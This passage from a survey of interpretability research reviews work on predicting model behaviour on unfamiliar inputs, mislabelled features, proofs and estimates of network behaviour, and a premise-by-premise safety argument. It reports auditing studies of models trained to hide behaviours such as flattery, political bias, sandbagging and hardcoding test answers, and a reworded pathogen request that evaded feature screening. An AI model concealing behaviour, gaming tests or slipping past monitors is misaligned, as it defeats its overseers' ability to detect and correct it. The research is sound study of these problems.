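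The researchers compared this with predicting the rule from each model's number of layers, number of heads and weight decay (a training setting that keeps weights small). The scores below give the chance that a randomly chosen nesting model ranks above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Basis for the prediction | New models, familiar training settings | New models, unfamiliar training settings |
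|---|---|---|
| Heads that track nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When other models with the same settings were available for comparison, the settings predicted the rule better than attention did. Attention predicted it better only for settings nobody had tried. None of these predictors used the models' outputs. Nearly all the models' verdicts on familiar strings were correct, so the verdicts could hardly have distinguished the models, but the models' confidence in them might have.

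The researchers also knew the two candidate rules, because they had built them into the data. Even so, eighteen one-layer models followed a third rule on the unfamiliar strings, judging them by their first bracket alone. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have misjudged half of the invalid ones. The researchers suspect it was left over from an early stage of training. An explanation based on familiar strings could have covered everything that mattered for those strings and still missed this rule.

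A second experiment used 79 language models that turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, so "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" becomes "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" A model that always moves the first auxiliary will instead write "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Again, the training sentences fitted both rules. Of the 59 models with an early head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary, 76% mostly followed the correct rule. The reported figures imply that about 40% of the other models did too, so the head is a useful but far from decisive sign. The models differed essentially only in their random starting points and the order of their training data, so their settings would not have helped predict which rule each one followed.

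### Correlates and mechanisms

The heads in the bracket models predicted use of the nesting rule, but they didn't necessarily carry it out. To test whether they did, the researchers forced every head to spread its attention evenly. Models then followed the rule less if they had heads that had always attended to positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. Other models had sign-matching heads, which had attended to those positions only when the string also ended with too many closing brackets. These models followed the rule more after the change, so the sign-matching heads had been making them follow it less, even though the presence of these heads predicted the rule.

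This reversal appeared when the researchers sorted heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. When they sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they had for the predictions, evening out the attention tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types of head. In the models that form questions, evening out the relevant heads' attention changed almost nothing.

A correlate can predict what an untouched network will do without causing it, just as a falling barometer predicts rain. But it is a poor guide to changing the network, because removing the sign-matching attention to stop a model from following the nesting rule would have strengthened the rule. A correlate may also fail to predict behaviour in a network trained differently, and without knowing the mechanism, we have little basis for saying when.

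Knowing a mechanism helps predict the effects of interventions, and it can reveal a weakness that no correlate would suggest, as the averaging of brackets did. But a mechanism found on familiar inputs may not be the one that matters on other inputs. In the bracket models, making all attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar strings. The two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). A quarter of the sign-matching heads also changed their pattern on unfamiliar strings.

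Hu and colleagues recommend looking for what stays the same as conditions change, which may be the overall algorithm even if different units carry it out. They also warn that the effect of an intervention can depend on how much time the system has to adjust. Briefly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but the birds recover their song after permanent damage to the same region.

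### Predicting which answers will be right

A large language model's behaviour can rarely be narrowed down to two known rules, so it is more practical to ask whether a model that can do a task in one form can do it in another. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on addition and subtraction, with numbers written as digits ("44 + 22 =") or as words in English, Spanish or Italian. Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits and much lower with words.

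For each model and format, the researchers estimated how much each MLP neuron contributed to the model's preference for its own answer, and called the top 1% the circuit. They then measured the overlap between each word circuit and the digit circuit by dividing the number of neurons in both by the number in at least one. Two random selections of 1% of neurons would have an overlap of about 0.005.

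| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with digit circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 |

Models did better on formats with more overlap, and in English and Spanish, models with more overlap also did better. The Italian correlation could be due to chance, since there were only 13 models. The pattern also held for single problems, though failure was easier to predict than success. A model almost always got a problem wrong when it made little use of its digit circuit. It was right more often when it used the circuit heavily, but it could still fail.

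In Llama 3.1 8B, de Varda and colleagues compared how well use of the circuit and the model's uncertainty predicted correctness. They measured uncertainty by how widely the model spread its probabilities over possible next tokens. The two were about equally informative in English, where uncertainty accounted for 11.9% of the variation in correctness and use of the circuit for 11.0%. Uncertainty was clearly better in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%) and Italian (11.1% against 6.0%). In all three languages, use of the circuit added some information beyond uncertainty, and it did at least as well as classifiers trained on the model's activations.

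De Varda and colleagues say they have no theory of why this works or when it would stop working. They know which neurons two formats share, but not what those neurons compute. The neurons might do the addition, or they might only recognise quantities. Their method requires running the model on each new problem and recording its answer, so it can flag an answer that is probably wrong but can't predict the answer beforehand.

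*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) relies more directly on a mechanism. One of its five tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two limits, and the unfamiliar version replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign. Suppose that, on familiar questions, the network computes whether the price is above the lower limit and stores the result in a known part of its activations. The researchers copy that part from the run on a new question into runs on several familiar questions. If these runs now give the network's answer to the new question, the stored result is probably determining that answer as it does on familiar questions, so the researchers predict that the answer is correct.

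On unfamiliar inputs, features with a known causal role predicted correctness better than the model's confidence did, and better than classifiers trained on activations chosen without regard to their role. The best method improved the average score by about 14%. This result is the strongest of the group in one respect, because it includes a comparison with a baseline that uses only outputs. It also suggests that causes usually predict more reliably than correlates, despite the result for the sign-matching heads. But the method assumes that a network reaches correct answers to new questions by the same steps as before, so it would underestimate the chance that an answer was right if the network had reached it another way.

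### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers often simplify a network before explaining it, which can remove what the network needs to handle new inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To choose a closing bracket, a head in the second layer has to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

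Reducing this head's queries and keys from 32 dimensions to four left nearly all predictions unchanged on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original network was still almost always right, but the simplified one often gave different answers, so relying on it would have led someone to underestimate the original. The simplification seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, but lost finer distinctions.

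Another simplification gave all of the head's attention to the best-matching position. The simplified network agreed with the original on new arrangements, but not on strings nested more deeply than any in training. On those strings, the original was about 75% accurate and the simplified network did slightly better, so this time the simplification overestimated the original's accuracy.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in models trained to continue Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go, though more deeply nested Java caused no clear problem. The gap was largest when a model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on such words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages.

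These were small networks, and the researchers simplified one head at a time. The same problem can affect sparse autoencoders and transcoders, because they also learn from a particular collection of text. The transcoder's errors on the request in scrambled spelling are an example.

### When a feature's label is wrong

A feature's label implies predictions about which new texts will activate the feature and, less directly, how the output will change if someone strengthens the feature. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tested both predictions in Llama 3.1 8B, using publicly available sparse autoencoders whose features another language model had labelled.

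Only some features behaved as labelled. One of these, a feature for coffee, was active on words like "espresso" in English and on the corresponding words in German and Japanese. Strengthening it changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

| Label | What the test found |
|---|---|
| References to coffee | Also active on "coffin" |
| The word "Morocco" and related concepts | Also active on "morsel" and "morals" |
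| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | Also active on exposure in photography |
| Climate change and its impacts | Active on about 97% of all tokens |

The second coffee feature appears to detect the letters "coff". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature was consistent, and a better label would have predicted both results. More detailed labels didn't solve the problem. One layer had five features with different coffee-related labels, but words chosen to fit one label often activated another of the five more strongly.

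Steering could also produce unexpected results when the label seemed right. A slight increase in a tennis feature changed the sport the model named as its favourite from baseball to soccer, and only a larger increase changed it to tennis. Strengthening a feature for coffee's effects on health first made the model mention coffee, then tea at a slightly higher setting. Each result is a single text generated with some randomness, so soccer and tea may have appeared by chance.

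Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand, so they can't estimate how common such failures are. They argue that finding even a few failures this easily is worrying if people want to rely on features for safety. They think the field should prioritise predicting and controlling outputs over interpreting what happens inside, much as regulators approve drugs based on trial results without fully understanding how the drugs work. That approach still faces the problem of new inputs, because drug trials are also most informative about patients like those who took part.

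### Searching for planted behaviour

In an auditing experiment, researchers train an unwanted behaviour into a model and see whether an investigator can find it. The investigator has to guess which situations will trigger the behaviour, and researchers can test whether access to the model's internals improves those guesses.

The largest comparison is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). It has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts.

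The researchers then added one tool at a time. Five used the model's internals, for example by listing active features or steering the model towards honesty. The table shows how much these five changed the success rate on average, depending on how the researchers had taught the model the behaviour and how hard they had trained it not to confess.

| Source of the hidden behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
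|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Milder | +0.9 points |
| Documents describing it | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

In the best tool, a second AI model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. The investigator succeeded 58.0% of the time with this tool, which did not use the target's internals. Without the second model, tools of this kind did no better than ordinary conversation, so most of the gain came from the variety of the prompts. Several of the tools that did use internals examined only 50 generic prompts, so the experiment compares particular tools and doesn't show how much internal access could help at its best.

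Access to a model's internals helped the investigator in one case but not in another. The first model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. Conversation alone revealed this in 1 of 16 attempts. When the investigator also used a sparse autoencoder, features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy, and it succeeded in 8 of 16. Two tools that didn't use the model's internals reached 15 of 16. The second model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. The autoencoder found features for the format of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about code. A more capable investigator might have used this evidence to form the right hypothesis.

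Tools that use a model's internals can also produce false leads. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and success with steering fell to 22.3%. In a blinded exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Black and colleagues (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025) likewise found that activations revealed more than transcripts about whether a model was hiding its abilities, but also raised false alarms.

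Behaviours that researchers plant in a model may be unusually easy to detect from its internals. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep a secret, such as a particular word or the user's gender. They trained early versions of the models for these two secrets on little else. This left traces in the models' activations, which made methods that read internals look unrealistically good at finding the word. The researchers corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated text to the training data.

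After the correction, information from the model's internals still helped a smaller AI model guess the secret in most settings. The same kind of information from models without the secret mostly didn't help, so the improvement didn't come only from giving the guesser more text. But when the question asked for the secret directly, writing the first words of the model's reply for it worked better, with over 90% success for two of the three kinds of secret. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations may not contain the secret at that point. Even an investigator who can read every activation therefore has to find an input that makes the model use the secret.

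## Proofs of behaviour built from explanations of parts

A proof covers every input in a stated range, so nobody has to find the input that triggers a behaviour. The networks that pick the largest of four numbers are small enough to show in detail how an explanation can lead to a proof, and why this becomes difficult in larger networks.

### From an explanation to a theorem

Gross and colleagues divide each proof into two parts. The first is a checker, a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The second is a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are:

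$$C(\theta) \le \text{accuracy}(\theta) \quad \text{for all weights } \theta$$

Running the checker $C$ on one network then proves a lower bound on that network's accuracy over the stated inputs. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of computation the checker does.

The explanation determines which parts of the calculation the checker follows closely and which it approximates crudely. It can also supply hints, such as how far apart the two largest numbers must be before the network is reliably right. Because the inequality holds for all weights, a wrong explanation can't produce a false theorem. For example, a checker that relies on the attention head favouring large numbers returns a uselessly low bound if the head actually favours small ones.

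A checker that always returns 0 gives a valid lower bound on any network's accuracy with no computation, while one that runs every input finds the exact accuracy but needs an enormous amount of computation. Any checker in between uses a pessimistic form of ablation, which sets the unexplained parts to the most harmful values they could take instead of their averages. It counts an input as correct only if the right answer still scores highest.

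### Shorter proofs for the largest of four numbers

These networks have one attention head, no MLP and no normalisation. Increasing a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24, almost regardless of the other numbers or their order. After the softmax, 40 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 39 and about 140 times as much as 36. The head then copies what it attends to, and a direct path from the last number in the list to the output adds a small contribution.

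The first way to shorten the proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. For example, if the network is right on simpler lists such as 5, 40, 5, 20 and 12, 40, 12, 20, it must also be right on 5, 40, 12, 20, because a mixture of 5 and 12 can't distort the output more than the worse of the two. The checker therefore needs to test only lists with at most three different numbers, using the worst order for each. That leaves fewer than 300,000 combinations of numbers instead of 16.8 million lists.

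Even shorter proofs avoid going through combinations of three numbers by treating all numbers well below the largest as one group and finding the worst case for different parts of the calculation separately. But these worst cases may be impossible together. In a made-up example, when the last number is even, one part of the network adds 10 to the right answer's lead and another subtracts 10. When it is odd, both add 0. Each part also varies by up to 1 in either direction for other reasons. Together, the two parts can never lower the lead by more than 2. But the worst case is −1 for the first part (last number odd) and −11 for the second (last number even), so adding them gives −12.

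Gross and colleagues avoid most of this loss by moving the first part's average for each last number into the second part before looking for the worst cases. The large effects then cancel, and the bound in the example becomes −2. This works well only if the first part depends mainly on the last number, and one learns whether it does by studying the network.

| What the checker does | Operations (approximate) | Accuracy proved, on average |
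|---|---|---|
| Runs every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Runs only lists with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Finds worst cases separately, after moving averages | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Finds worst cases separately, without moving averages | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Moves averages and reduces the attention scores to their main pattern | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Does the same, with a cheaper bound on the rest of the scores | 2 million | 31.6% |

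The last two proofs save no computation at this size, though the computation for their attention part would grow more slowly with the range of numbers. All the short proofs also still require multiplying out the matrices for the copying step. Gross and colleagues think they could not shorten this part of the proofs because they don't understand how the network copies 64 different numbers through only 32 dimensions.

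To compare how much understanding the proofs use, the researchers counted the quantities left to measure after accepting the structure each proof assumes. Running the network on every list leaves about a billion, the second proof in the table leaves about 16,000, and the shorter proofs leave 4,000 to 8,000. Proofs that used more understanding, and so left less to measure, tended to be shorter. The accuracy of the understanding also mattered. Among proofs that reduced the attention scores to one pattern, the bounds were usually tighter for networks whose scores were closer to one pattern, even when the proofs were equally long.

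With lists of four numbers, one can run the model on every list. The method is more useful with lists of 20 numbers, where running every list would take about $10^{21}$ times as much computation as training GPT-3. For these longer lists, the second kind of proof in the table still guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average, in under two minutes. Sampling suggests the true accuracy is about 99.5%.

Gross and colleagues don't claim that this approach will scale to language models. They see the proofs as a way to score explanations, since a good explanation should give a short, tight proof. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, also call compact proofs promising after comparing four interpretability methods by standards from the philosophy of science, though Jaburi had contributed to one of the original proofs. The first step towards proofs for networks that people use would be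 to handle the missing parts, MLPs and normalisation. Gross and colleagues announced follow-up work on a one-layer network with an MLP, but many interactions between units arise in these parts.

### Small errors without structure

The attention scores in these networks come from multiplying four matrices. One pattern, "larger numbers score higher", accounts for nearly all of the product and is about 620 times as strong as the next. After Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix, the remainders looked like noise. To complete a proof, they needed a limit on how much these remainders could change the difference between two numbers' scores.

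The table shows the limits for one network. A singular value measures how much a matrix stretches a vector, and a matrix's Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

| Method | Limit on the change |
|---|---|
| Multiply the four remainders and look at the result | 1.85 (exact) |
| Multiply them, then use the largest singular value | 10.7 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four | 43 |
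| Multiply the Frobenius norms of the four | 2,732 |

On the same scale, making a number larger by 1 raises its score by about 7. The true error is therefore too small to make the head score 39 above 40. A limit of 43 is only enough to prove that 40 scores higher than numbers up to 33. A limit of 2,732 is useless, because the scores of 0 and 63 differ by only about 440. A cleverer method brought the limit down to 5.67 without multiplying out all four matrices, but the version that needed the least computation gave 97.

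The limits that take little compute are so high because they are calculated as if each matrix stretches most in exactly the direction that the previous one stretched most. Nothing in the network makes these directions line up, but to rule it out, the proof must either explain why they don't or multiply the matrices in full, which is the computation it was supposed to avoid.

The same problem arises between layers. Suppose the explanation of each layer is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, and each layer can multiply an error it receives by at most $L$. With $n$ layers, the first layer's error passes through $n-1$ others, the second's through $n-2$, and so on, so

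$$\text{total error} \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1}$$

When $L$ is 1, the sum is $n\varepsilon$. The table uses 30 layers and an error of 0.01 per layer. The last column shows the typical total if the errors are equally large but independent and random in sign.

| Amplification per layer ($L$) | Worst case | Typical total, independent errors |
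|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.38 |
| 1.5 | about 3,800 | about 1,700 |

If the errors are independent, their total is two to six times smaller here, but amplification affects it far more. In a transformer, the residual stream carries earlier errors forward, so a proof can't use an $L$ below 1 unless someone shows that later layers shrink those errors. The actual amplification is probably much smaller than a provable upper bound, because a random error seldom points in the direction that a layer stretches most.

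Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why random errors do not build up across layers. If so, even a very good explanation of every layer might not lead to a short proof about the whole network. They suggest that future work could replace worst-case proofs with estimates of typical behaviour.

### Estimates instead of proofs

Such a heuristic estimate treats anything without known structure as random. When Gross and colleagues replaced the four remainders with random numbers of the same spread, the largest change in a score difference averaged 1.31. That is 29% below the true value of 1.85, whereas the limit from Frobenius norms was nearly 1,500 times too high. But the true value was about four standard deviations above the random average, so the remainders weren't pure noise, and treating them as noise underestimates the error.

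The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes using such estimates to find out how often a model would do something catastrophic. A second program would check the model's outputs for catastrophes, and the estimate would be the probability that it reports one. Running the model on random inputs is a poor way to measure this probability if catastrophes are very rare. Suppose the second program reports a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$, so seeing one would take around $10^{18}$ samples, while about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately.

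The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A few million sample runs would reveal this mistake, but not if all the probabilities were much smaller.

The Alignment Research Center therefore wants estimators that take an explanation of the network's structure as well as its weights. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, holds that every type of network has an estimator that, with the right explanation, does at least as well as sampling. In its simplest form, the estimate $G$ of a network's average output must satisfy

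$$\big(G - \mathbb{E}[M(x)]\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}[M(x)]$$

using about as much computation as running the network $M$ on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs. The right-hand side is the squared error one would expect from averaging those runs.

The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", a term the group uses without a formal definition. Roughly, this means that its estimate can't rely on untested inputs resembling tested ones. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, its known structure suggests an average output of 0, and it outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs tried. Sampling would put the average at 1. Until the explanation included a reason for the output of 1, a mechanistic estimator would put the average at about 0.0001, using 0 as the average for the untested inputs. This rule makes sense if a model may have learned to behave well on the inputs people are likely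 to test.

Because a program uses these explanations, they could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. Guarantees would then not depend on human understanding, but they would still require an account of how the parts work together. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, considers checking a model one neuron at a time, on the grounds that no single neuron can be deceptive. It calls this an extremely bad approach, because deception would lie in how the neurons interact. The parts would have to be harmless individually and unable to combine into something harmful.

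So far, the method works best on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of MLPs with random weights by tracking the distribution of activations from layer to layer, instead of following individual inputs. If the input to a neuron has a bell-shaped distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neuron turns negative values into zero, a formula gives its average output as 0.40. A neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs, so its average input depends on their averages, and the spread of its input depends on how much they vary, both individually and together. The method can also track relationships among three or four neurons at a time, but the computation required grows with the number of neurons in each group.

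In networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four layers they were 10 to 100 times as efficient, and with eight the most detailed versions began to do worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations, but other overheads take up most of the current code's running time. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, for a given level of detail $K$, the squared error grows at most in proportion to $(\text{depth}/\text{width})^K$. If $K$ is 4, going from two layers to eight would multiply this limit by 256. The limit grows steeply with depth, but not exponentially as the worst-case formula does.

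The results for rare events are the most relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output neuron would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. For events rarer than 1 in 5,695, estimating the probability from that many samples is less accurate than guessing zero. Their method had a typical error below 30% for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, and it outperformed every alternative they tried for probabilities down to roughly 1 in 50 million.

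They proved, for a restricted class of neurons, that the error is small on average over random weights, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for any particular network. Trained networks are a bigger problem because training selects weights for their effect on the output, so treating them as random can be badly wrong. The Alignment Research Center plans to watch training and record structure as it forms, since that structure might be impossible to recover from the finished weights. But according to the same researcher, the group doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this kind.

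Progress may come from outside the Alignment Research Center. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the center offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates, but only for random networks. AIcrowd, which is running the contest with the center, says the ultimate goal is methods for trained networks, which it calls "remarkably hard".

Heuristic estimates are also more vulnerable than proofs to wrong explanations. A wrong explanation can make an estimate too high or too low, but it only weakens a compact proof, without making it false. The Alignment Research Center doesn't require its estimators to check that an explanation is true. It argues that an explanation built up alongside training would come with a guarantee of accuracy on average over training runs. Such a guarantee would give less assurance about a particular model than about the method as a whole.

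### Certified circuits in small regions

Researchers can also keep worst-case proofs but apply them to a smaller range of inputs. Programs called neural network verifiers do this. A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a forbidden kind of output, and tries to prove that no input in the region leads to that output. In networks made of simple pieces, such as neurons that turn negative values into zero, it can in principle settle the question exactly, but it usually computes limits on the output that are a little too wide because that is faster.

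Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to find circuits in image classifiers. Ordinary tests compare a circuit with its network on a list of images. Their first guarantee covers the infinitely many images within a small distance of those on the list. On all of these, the circuit's output must stay within a chosen tolerance of the network's output while everything outside the circuit is held at fixed values. To prove this, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input, and have the verifier check that the two outputs never differ by more than the tolerance.

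The second guarantee covers the choice of replacement values. The circuit runs on one of the listed images, while the units outside it take the values they would have on some other image, as in resample ablation. The verifier has to show that the circuit's output stays close to the network's no matter which of the infinitely many images in a continuous region supplies the replacement values.

According to Hadad and colleagues, circuits found by sampling-based methods can stop matching the network after even a tiny change to the input. Certified circuits are proven to keep matching it within the regions their proofs cover, but each attempt to remove a unit requires a new proof. For a network with 1,000 candidate units, their simplest search takes about 1,000 proofs. Ensuring that no single unit can still be removed from the resulting circuit can take up to a million. This helps explain why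 they worked with small vision models that are standard in verification research.

Even a perfect certificate doesn't make a circuit unique. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. Six units feed a final step that outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

| Unit | Value |
|---|---|
| $v_1$ | $x_2$ |
| $v_2$ and $v_3$ | $x_1$ |
| $v_4$ and $v_5$ | 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, otherwise 0 |
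| $v_6$ | always 0 |

The two units in each identical pair cancel, so the network always outputs $x_2$. The circuit with only $v_1$ reproduces this output exactly. So does the circuit with $v_2$ and $v_4$, which shares no units with the first and becomes wrong if either unit is removed. Both circuits stay correct when all other units take their values from a different input, because those values always cancel.

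The regions are also small, which matters for safety. A certificate for all images close to a photograph of a dog covers slightly altered versions of that photograph but not a new photograph of another dog. Covering new photographs would require many more regions or much larger ones, and the verifier's limits tend to become too wide to be useful as regions grow.

### How far a replacement model can differ from the original

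For language models, Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied a verifier to sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which many explanations use in place of the original activations or MLPs. They first tested whether the explanations stay the same when a sentence is reworded. In one example, the leading features were about growing a pathogen. When one word was replaced with a synonym, the leading features were about workplace culture, so someone screening requests by their features might have let the reworded request through.

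They listed the 20 most active features before and after a change and measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap score is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one, so lists that share half their features score 0.33. The table gives averages across layers for five of the nine combinations of model and stand-in.

| Model and stand-in | One word replaced by a synonym | Sentence fully rephrased |
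|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 1.5B, sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.20 |

Full rephrasing replaced most of the leading features in three of the nine combinations on average, and in at least six of the nine in the worst layer. Substituting a single synonym usually left more than half of them in place. Some of these changes may be correct, because rewording can also change the original model's output. Ladner and Althoff found that one synonym changed the original model's predicted next token in 21% of cases. A stand-in whose features never changed would score perfectly on this test even though it revealed nothing about the model.

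They therefore also measured how far each stand-in's output can be from the output it is meant to reproduce. For a given layer, they took the activations produced by rewordings of a sentence and the whole region between them. The verifier then proved an upper limit on the error in any single number of the output across that region. An automated search for large errors found a lower figure that the error can reach, so the true maximum lies between the two.

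In an early layer of GPT-2, the limit for the sparse autoencoder was below 1, about as much as rewording the sentence can change the model's own activations. Both figures rose in later layers, so overly conservative proofs don't fully explain the growing gap. Ladner and Althoff doubt that explanations of the late layers are still meaningful.

Training the autoencoder to do well on the verifier's test lowered the proven limit in layer 6 by about 90%. It also reduced the number of active features by 81%, to about 14 on average, which should make explanations easier to read. But only two or three of the 20 leading features could be proven to stay in the top 20 throughout the region. The others may also stay there, but someone who relies on a particular feature to detect dangerous requests would usually have no guarantee that it will.

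Each of these proofs applies to only one layer. The region for layer 6 comes from a sample of rewordings, so it may not contain every activation that layer 6 could receive, even for rewordings of the same sentence. Connecting the layers would require proving that every possible output of one layer lies inside the region certified for the next. Ladner and Althoff report that their region for layer 6 is still about five times too small for this. Enlarging it would probably weaken the limit for that layer and might require larger regions in all later layers. They hope that more computation, and retraining the language model itself to react less to small changes, will eventually make it possible to connect the layers.

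## The argument from understood parts to a safe system, premise by premise

If researchers managed to connect the layers, they would have a readable stand-in for a whole language model and a proven limit on how far the model can differ from it. They still would not know whether the model is safe, because a dangerous model can also be described accurately. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) suggests how they might find out.

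Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wants to be able to make claims like "a model will never lie". Machine learning normally works with averages over many inputs, and an average can't show that something never happens. Nobody can check every input or every combination of activations. But a network might have few enough features to list, and Olah thinks a complete list would, in some sense, cover everything the model does. Researchers could then check each feature for danger. He calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

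### Six premises

A complete list of harmless features doesn't guarantee safety by itself. In its strongest form, the argument needs six premises.

| Premise | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The descriptions include every part that could make a difference to the harmful behaviour. |
| Accuracy | Each description is right, or wrong by no more than a known amount. |
| Combination | There is a rule for working out from the descriptions what the parts do together. |
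| Range | The first three premises hold for every input the system will receive in use. |
| Definition | Someone can state the harmful behaviour in terms of the network's internal parts. |
| Stability | The network and its setting stay as they were during the analysis. |

Let $h(x)$ measure how close the network comes to the harmful behaviour on input $x$, with harm beginning at $t$. Let $\hat h(x)$ be the same quantity worked out from the descriptions, and let $X$ be the set of all inputs the system will receive. If

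$$|h(x) - \hat h(x)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \hat h(x) < t - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

then $h(x) < t$ for every $x \in X$, so the harm never happens. For example, let harm begin at 1, and suppose the descriptions never give a value above 0.7. If they are wrong by at most 0.2, the network stays at or below 0.9 and is safe. If they could be wrong by 0.4, the network might reach 1.1, and the argument proves nothing.

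Coverage and accuracy determine $\varepsilon$, the combination rule gives $\hat h$, and the definition gives $h$ and $t$. Stability is necessary because $h$ belongs to the network that researchers analysed, which may not be the one people use. The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt at least one premise.

### Coverage

Superposition is the main obstacle to listing features. In a 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah said that the field's impact on safety would "rise or fall" on it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reports that the company found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but that even a small model may have a billion or more.

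On those figures, the list was at most about 3% complete. A random 3% of features would have a 3% chance of including any particular dangerous one. For a behaviour that depends on five features, the chance of including at least one of them would be 14%. The real chances may be lower, because a sparse autoencoder reduces its average error very little by learning a feature that is almost never active.

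Even a complete list of features would leave something out if some of what a network does doesn't consist of features. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions whether going through all the features is a good strategy in that case.

The best reply is that a description can be incomplete as long as researchers show that whatever it leaves out can't change the outcome. Sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition both leave a remainder that researchers can measure, so they could treat it as one more part. But a guarantee needs a limit on the remainder's largest effect, and the average effect can be a poor guide to the largest. In the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, an adversary could change the output completely using only pieces that the method had rated unimportant.

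### Accuracy

Labels can be wrong, as with the coffee feature, which detected the letters "coff". Careful explanations of small networks can also be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe three research teams' attempts to explain networks that had learned group operations, which are rules for combining things such as rotations. The first team published its explanation in 2023. A year later, the second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, the third team showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader account that included them.

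Gao (2025), who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, replies in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that researchers can measure how good their explanations are. His proposed tests include causal scrubbing and replacing a network's activations with values predicted from the descriptions. If performance drops in either test, the explanation is missing something.

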